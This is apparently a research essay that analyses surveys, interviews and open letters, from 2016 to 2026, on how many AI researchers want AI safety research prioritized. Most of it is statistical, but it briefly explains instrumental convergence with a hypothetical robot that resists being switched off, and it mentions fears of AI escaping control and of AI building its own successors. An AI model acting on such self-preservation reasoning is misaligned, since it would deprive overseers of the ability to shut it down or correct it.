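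AI Impacts has published anonymized data from the 2022 and 2023 surveys online. If the data include each respondent's time in the field, anyone could use them to test this more directly by looking at people who had worked in AI for at least eight years by 2023. If about half of them wanted more safety research, newcomers must have driven the rise. If 65% or 70% did, either established researchers had changed their minds or those who left had been less supportive than those who stayed.

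A still better test may already exist. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked those who took part the same questions as before. Neither the 2022 results page nor the journal article reports how these people answered the priority question. If they replied at the same rate as the 2016 respondents did in 2019, about 40 of the 167 people who answered the priority question in 2016 would have answered it again in 2022. That would be enough to detect a large shift in one direction but not a small one.

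## Whether views on risk and timelines moved as well

If researchers came to want more safety research because they saw AI as more dangerous or as advancing faster, their forecasts should have changed too. The ESPAI collected such forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### The forecasts beside the support share

Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and how it would affect humanity in the long run. For the long-run effect, they divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). They also estimated the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which technological progress becomes many times faster once AI systems take over research.

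| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Support share** | **49%** | **69%** | **70%** |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Respondents who saw faster progress in the second half of their career | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median chance | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean chance | – | 14% | 9% |
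| Respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median chance | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI, median chance | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI, median chance | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion, median view | about even | about even | about even |

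Most of these figures come from the journal article by Grace and colleagues, and those on the intelligence explosion from their 2024 preprint.

Support and the forecasts moved at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by 20 percentage points, while the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while support rose by one point.

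The forecast date for HLMI had barely changed by 2022, but Grace pointed out that year that the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. This gave researchers who care about how much time is left to prepare some reason to be more worried. The wait fell by even more in 2023, to 24 years, but support for prioritizing safety research hardly changed.

Other answers give little sign that respondents thought AI was speeding up before 2022. Fewer respondents in 2022 than in 2016 said that progress in their own area had accelerated during their career. Views on an intelligence explosion also barely changed. According to AI Impacts, 51% of respondents in 2016 and 54% in 2022 said the argument for one had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

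Timelines and support for safety research may not move together. A Slate Star Codex post discussing the 2016 survey noted that someone can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and want preparations to start now. Earlier research had found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

### How much the risk estimates can show

The constant median of 5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the many answers of exactly 5% hold it in place.

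In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) charted every individual answer from 2016 and 2022. Grace considered the most notable change to be a new group of very pessimistic respondents in 2022. Some researchers in the later sample were therefore much more worried than the median respondent, although a quarter of respondents that year put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

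The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the organizers also asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and those answers hardly changed. Grace and colleagues report that the mean estimate went from 15.7% to 16.2% for extinction caused by AI advances, and from 20.5% to 19.4% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so a fall of around 3 points could have gone undetected. It is therefore unclear whether researchers became less worried about catastrophe that year.

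Even if they did, support might not have fallen by much. Suppose the link between perceived risk and support were as strong as the 2022 figures allow, so that everyone who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more wanted more safety research. Support among the other respondents would then have been about 40%. If 10 in every 100 respondents moved from the first group to the second, overall support would fall by 6 points, from 69% to 63%. The interval for the actual change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7, which just excludes this extreme case but is compatible with a moderately strong link.

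### What did change between 2016 and 2022

Researchers became less optimistic. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, which could have made some of them more supportive of safety research without making them expect extinction.

The timing of the loss of optimism fits only part of the rise in support. In the 2019 survey, the median chance of an extremely good outcome was still 20%, and the median for an extremely bad one was 2%. About 70% of those with an opinion already wanted more safety research. The comparison is loose because the 2019 survey used different definitions of HLMI and safety research, but it suggests much of the growth in support came before the loss of optimism.

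Answers to the questions about Stuart Russell's argument on capable systems with slightly wrong goals match the rise in support much more closely. The 2016 figures are from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues.

| View of Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| More or much more valuable to work on than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
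| Less or much less valuable to work on | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Harder or much harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share calling the problem very important and the share calling it more valuable to work on than other problems each rose by 19 points. Support for safety research rose by 20 points. Even if only 100 people had answered in each year, chance alone would produce a rise from 8% to 27% less than once in 1,000 times.

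This makes it harder to attribute the rise in support to a changed reading of the priority question. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument and judged the problem it describes. The questions about that problem don't depend on what "AI safety research" brings to mind, include no example about the benefits of AI, and don't ask anyone to estimate how much priority safety gets now. If the rise came only from one of those features of the priority question, the answers about Russell's problem should not have changed. Those answers are also the best evidence in the ESPAI that opinion among respondents changed, although newcomers with different views could have shifted the answers to both sets of questions.

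Even after this shift, researchers in 2023 did not generally consider the alignment problem, the preprint's term for Russell's concern, more valuable to work on than other AI problems. About as many rated it less valuable as rated it more valuable. In 2016, those who rated it less valuable outnumbered all the others by almost two to one.

### What supporters of safety research also believed

The 2023 survey gives more detail about the other opinions held alongside support for prioritizing safety research. The totals for any two views are enough to calculate the smallest possible share of researchers who hold both. If 70% hold one view and 86% hold another, at least 56% must hold both.

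Eighty-six percent of respondents said that AI-generated false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, so at least four in five supporters of more safety research must have shared that concern. Seventy-three percent were worried about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which means at least about three in five supporters were too.

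Belief in a sizable risk of catastrophe was less common. Only 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so at least 32% of researchers, or almost half of the supporters, wanted more safety research while putting it below 10%. Even a 5% chance of human extinction could easily be enough to make someone want more research.

Wanting more safety research also did not imply wanting to slow AI down. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future:

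| Preferred rate | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35% of researchers preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. At least half of those who wanted more safety research must have been content with the current speed or wanted to go faster. At least 8% of all researchers wanted both faster progress and more safety research, which is reasonable for someone who sees safety work as part of building good technology.

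Most respondents (55%) also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. The figure was 59% in 2022, so it changed little during a year of public warnings about AI. At least a quarter of researchers must have held this view while also wanting more safety research.

AI Impacts categorized 74 written answers from the 2016 survey about what researchers thought people misunderstood about AI. The most common specific complaint, from 13 people, was that the public underestimates how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 objected to the expectation that AI will control people or come into conflict with them. A researcher can hold both views and still want systems that fail less often or are harder to misuse.

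### Explanations that fit the mismatch

Researchers may have come to want more safety research because of problems that have little to do with HLMI. Deepfakes began to spread in late 2017, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to political manipulation in 2018. That would explain why support rose while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not. The high levels of concern in 2023 fit this account. So does a British survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, in which only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

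But this explanation of the rise is conjecture, because the ESPAI did not include questions about these harms until 2023. Researchers might have been just as worried about them in 2016. The explanation also fits poorly with the following period, when ChatGPT made it far easier to produce convincing falsehoods but support did not grow. And it doesn't explain why researchers came to take Russell's problem more seriously.

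Support for safety research can depend on how respectable the field seems and what people think research can achieve, as well as on how much danger they see. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in both 2016 and 2022 and still change their answer about research. In 2016 they might have thought that nobody could do useful work on the problem, or that only philosophers were interested in it. By 2022 they could have seen colleagues publish on it at conferences they attended. Discussing the first survey in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) similarly noted that someone who expects a terrible outcome might not support safety research because they think the situation is hopeless.

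Respectability seems the most plausible explanation for the rise, mainly because it also fits the large increase in the share of researchers calling Russell's problem hard. In 2016, many researchers may have assumed that giving a machine the right goals was a matter of careful programming, and later come to see it as a proper research problem. Still, the surveys contain no question about whether safety research is respectable or likely to succeed, so this too is conjecture.

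Support may have reached a ceiling by 2022, with nearly everyone open to wanting more safety research already wanting it. This could explain only the plateau, and not very well. Researchers who already answered "more" could still have moved to "much more" as HLMI came to seem closer, but the share choosing "much more" stayed at about a third. A ceiling could explain that too only if most supporters wanted just a moderate increase whatever the timeline, which is possible but untested.

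In 2023, shorter timelines may have raised support while lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe reduced it, so that the two effects cancelled out. Researchers may also have thought that society was already giving safety more priority, which would have hidden a rise in the priority they wanted. Both ideas are conjecture, and answers to the direct questions about extinction stayed steady, which is some evidence against the first.

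Researchers may have understood "AI safety research" differently in 2022 than in 2016, which could have changed their answers even if their forecasts stayed the same. This probably happened to some extent, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because answers about Russell's problem moved by about as much.

### The missing correlations

These comparisons all use totals. A more direct test would be whether people who see more danger, or expect HLMI sooner, are more likely to want more safety research. Nobody appears to have published such correlations for the priority question. The 2016 results page from AI Impacts includes correlations between other questions, and Grace and colleagues compare forecasts by region, seniority and workplace, but neither source links the forecasts to support for safety research.

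Grace and colleagues compare risk estimates by how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They report that 71% of those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it "very little" or "a little". These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. If they were right, only about 25 of the nearly 1,000 remaining respondents could have given such an outcome a chance of 10% or more. The comparison is therefore not a safe basis for guessing who supports safety research.

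The missing analysis would be easy to do with the anonymized data. Everyone in the 2023 survey received the question about HLMI's long-run effects, so nearly all of the 1,329 people who answered the priority question should have given a risk estimate too. A sample that size would detect a correlation as weak as 0.08 about 80% of the time. If support were almost as high among people who gave an extremely bad outcome no chance as among those who gave it at least a 10% chance, fear of catastrophe could not be the main reason researchers want more safety research. A large gap would make it much harder to explain why forecasts stayed flat between 2016 and 2022.

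## Other surveys and interviews of AI researchers, 2022 to 2026

Support for prioritizing AI safety research may have changed since October 2023. Repeating the priority question would be the best way to find out, but most later studies asked other questions, often of different people. These studies are more useful for understanding what supporters want than for estimating how many there are.

### The 2024 ESPAI

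AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and it has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey covers people who had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because 2,778 people answered its 2023 survey.

The rest of the title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' concern hadn't faded by 2024. But forecasts and support for safety research have changed independently before. The data showing support rising from 49% to 70% end in 2023, and the 2024 round is the first place to check for a newer figure.

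If the priority question again went to about half of the respondents, roughly 750 people answered it, and the margin of error for the share in support would be about 3 points at 95% confidence. Given the uncertainty in the 2023 figure as well, any result from 66% to 74% would be compatible with no change since 2023, but a return to the 2016 level would be well outside that range.

### Few researchers name extinction first

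In June and July 2024, a team at University College London ran a survey with more respondents than any round of the ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses. Responsible AI UK's finding that only 3% of researchers worried most about AI threatening human existence comes from the same survey, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

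The team found respondents through an online repository of preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. It collected papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from January 2020 to February 2024, and emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors. The sample is broader than the ESPAI's because it includes researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI, whether or not a leading conference has accepted their work. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

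The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 (4.3%). The team didn't pay respondents, whereas AI Impacts offered $50 in 2023 and got a 15% response rate. With so few replies, one kind of researcher could easily be overrepresented, but this probably doesn't much affect the finding that existential risk was the main worry of 3%. If those researchers had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be about 6%.

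The 3% comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which people answered in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. No worry came close to dominating. The most common were malicious use, misuse and misinformation, followed by the loss of jobs (7%), the public's misunderstanding of AI (5%), general effects on society (5%) and hype (5%). Alignment and control came up in 4% of answers, so at most about 7% mentioned either existential risk or alignment.

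O'Donovan's team calls this result a corrective to what it sees as a focus on speculative, long-term risks in AI safety. The result is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but much weaker evidence about how many take it seriously, because the question asked for only one worry. False information worried 86% of respondents in the 2023 ESPAI, but only 9% named it as their main worry in the London survey less than a year later. Concern surely didn't fall that much in that time. The 3% figure for existential risk is likewise compatible with the ESPAI's finding that 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

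O'Donovan and colleagues associate "AI safety" mainly with existential risk, while the ESPAI defines it much more broadly. Research that fits the ESPAI's definition could help with most of the common worries in the London survey, including misuse, bias (4.5%) and poor performance (4%). It could do less about hype, and people who worry most about hype might well want less talk of AI safety.

The team ran its survey once and didn't ask about research priorities in the sections it analyzes, so the results can't show whether support has held. But they make it harder to interpret the 70% figure from 2023 as support for research on extinction.

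Supporting safety research also doesn't imply a gloomy view of AI. Only 9% of the London respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were larger or the two were about equal. If 70% of the same population supported safety research, as in the ESPAI, at most about one in eight supporters would think the risks outweigh the benefits. When respondents picked possible harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier government survey.

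### Three other surveys

O'Donovan's team also reviews other recent surveys, two of which help explain how researchers can be both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, and another 21% were simply positive. Someone who expects both great benefits and serious dangers has an obvious reason to want more safety research, but not to want less AI.

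The other survey asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to choose between two aims. About 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. This comes closer to a tradeoff than the priority question does, since respondents had to choose one aim over the other. But the first option is hard to dislike, and about 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI anyway.

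The same review reports that the 1,013 AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center shared the public's desire for more regulation. Like the priority question, this compares what people want with what they think already exists. It suggests that experts' desire for more is not limited to research that would bring money into their own field, although the two questions were answered by different groups of experts.

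### Support without much knowledge of the field

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts knew the concepts of AI safety and asked for their views on the field's claims. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship program in Cambridge that Field took part in.

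Respondents rated nine statements. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table gives 77%). Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, agreed with this statement more than any other group, but they raised the overall figure only slightly. Even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too.

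According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. For example, a delivery robot can't deliver anything when it's switched off, so a sufficiently capable one might resist being switched off even though nobody told it to value its own survival. Many arguments that AI could escape human control rely on this idea.

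The 21% in the abstract seems to be a mistake. In the results, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had "only heard of" it, so at least 37% knew something about it. The 21% appears to be the share who knew it fairly well or well. Even so, far more respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned than knew about the concept. Since 77% agreed and 63% had at most heard of the concept, at least 40% of respondents must have been in both groups, which is more than half of those who agreed.

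Some respondents may have thought about AI systems resisting shutdown without knowing the technical name for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of *empirical risk minimization*, the standard name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data, which nearly every machine learning researcher does. But a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is harder to attribute to vocabulary because the term is much more common.

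Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggests that any effort to persuade them should start by explaining those concepts. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. The correlation may also be largely due to the safety researchers in the sample, who were both very worried and very well informed. In the 2019 survey, familiarity was only weakly linked to support for safety research. Among the academics in Field's sample, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet their average answer to the statement about catastrophic risks was almost exactly "agree".

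Such support resembles most people's support for cancer research. They want fewer deaths from cancer and trust specialists to decide how to achieve that, which is reasonable, but a funder couldn't use their support to choose between screening and gene therapy. Similarly, the share of researchers who support prioritizing AI safety research is decent evidence that they endorse the aim of making AI safer, but only weak evidence that they find the field's arguments or projects convincing.

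Other answers in Field's survey suggest that the endorsement is fairly shallow. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least 20% must have agreed both with that and with the statement that researchers should be concerned. Someone could hold both views if they thought the risk was real but exaggerated. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which may have raised both figures. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Of the nine statements, this is the closest to the priority question, and the result is consistent with the ESPAI, in which a small minority wanted less safety research in every round.

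Field's statement about catastrophic risks is narrower than the priority question, because it leaves out everyday reliability and bias. It also doesn't mention the current level of concern or address what society should do. The 77% agreement suggests that many researchers will still endorse concern about safety when the question specifically mentions catastrophe, but a single survey of 111 people can't show whether more of them would have done so in 2016.

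In March 2022, a few months before the second ESPAI, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about AI risk. Field reports that machine learning researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers, and wanted it to be more technical and less philosophical. This preference fits the idea that safety research gained support by becoming more respectable, since far more writing of that kind existed in 2022 than in 2016, but the interviews can't show that reading it changed anyone's mind.

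### Slowing AI down

Some later surveys asked how fast AI should advance, a more demanding question than whether society should prioritize safety research. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published by the Canadian news site Digital Journal on 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

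Three earlier surveys included related questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred slower progress. In the London survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible (Tech Brew, 2025). Field asked when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Date | What respondents judged | More cautious answers | Less cautious answers |
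| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | The best rate of AI progress over the next five years | 35% slower | 38% faster, 27% current speed |
| June to July 2024 | Developing AI as fast as possible | About 40% against | 29% in favor |
| By January 2025 | When to build AGI | 42% "eventually, but not soon", 7% never | 28% soon, 23% as fast as possible |
| Reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier development | More than half in favor | – |

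The cautious answers become more common down the table, but this is not a trend like the ESPAI's, because no two of these surveys asked the same question and each drew on a different group of people. A researcher could want to build AGI "eventually, but not soon" and still want faster progress in medical imaging, or oppose development "as fast as possible" but be happy with the current speed.

The answer choices could account for much of the difference between 2023 and 2026. In the ESPAI, 27% chose the current speed. If the survey hadn't offered that answer and those people had divided evenly between slower and faster, about 48% would have chosen slower progress without anyone changing their mind. Judging whether the 2026 result represents a large shift therefore requires knowing the exact choices and who answered, so a headline figure from a news report is weak evidence either way.

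The thermostat problem also applies to speed. Someone who was comfortable with the pace in 2023 could want to slow down in 2026 just to return to that pace.

Sandle writes that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. According to the ESPAI's figures, this was already true in 2023. The 2026 report is mild evidence that support for safety research has held, since researchers are unlikely to have lost interest in making AI safer while so many of them wanted to slow it down. But some may want a slowdown because they doubt that research can make the systems safe in time. Finding out would require survey questions about both a slowdown and safety research.

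### Interviews about AI that builds AI

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That proportion is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, mainly because they had worked on or thought about this subject, and such people are likely to take it more seriously than other researchers do. The team found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. It found eight through workshops on related topics and ten through professional networks and the recommendations of earlier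 interviewees. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company.

The interviewees most often worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Almost all the interviewees favored making companies disclose more, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them.

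Researchers who agreed about a danger thus still disagreed about the remedy, and the most popular remedy was transparency. The priority question measures only whether people want more safety research. Someone who fears secret progress inside companies might answer "more" but care far more about disclosure rules, particularly because outside researchers can't study a model that a company never releases.

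The interviewees at AI companies also took the prospect of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. Field returned to these interviews in August 2026 in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writing that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. If the difference between company researchers and academics extends beyond the 25 interviewees, surveys of published authors may capture it poorly. In 2023, industry researchers were less likely than others to answer the ESPAI, and staff who work on unpublished models may never get an invitation. Industry researchers' views could have changed a good deal since 2023 without much effect on the support share.

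*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgments over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. These judgments can help someone decide which risks to work on first, but they aren't evidence of whether the wider field wants more work on AI risk, because these experts have already chosen to do it.

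### Open letters

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), nearly as many people as the 1,329 who answered the priority question in 2023. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter warns that automated AI research could move too fast for people to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. According to Fortune (2026), the signers' central fear is the combination of AI systems that take over the design of their successors and AI systems that behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

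Some of those tools would count as AI safety research under the ESPAI's definition, so most signers would probably answer "more" to the priority question. But the number of signers can't be converted into a share of support. In the 2023 survey, about 400 of the 1,329 respondents did not want safety research prioritized more, and a letter doesn't record how many people hold that view. The signers would be 12% of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000 of them, and about 3% if they had 40,000. Even those percentages would be hard to interpret, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never opened the email. The signers also include employees of all kinds, whereas the ESPAI surveys published authors.

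Publicly asking for the means to slow down one's own employer's work could be awkward for a researcher, while clicking "much more" in a confidential survey carries no such risk. A thousand signatures therefore show, in a way surveys don't, that a substantial number of people hold this view strongly enough to put their names to it.

Letters can also make existing opinions visible. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its short text aims to overcome this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, similarly wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. If letters work this way, a large number of signatures may mean that people who were already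 worried have become more willing to say so.

The ESPAI results are consistent with that. Support for prioritizing safety research was almost the same in October 2023 as in the summer of 2022, although two prominent letters appeared in between.
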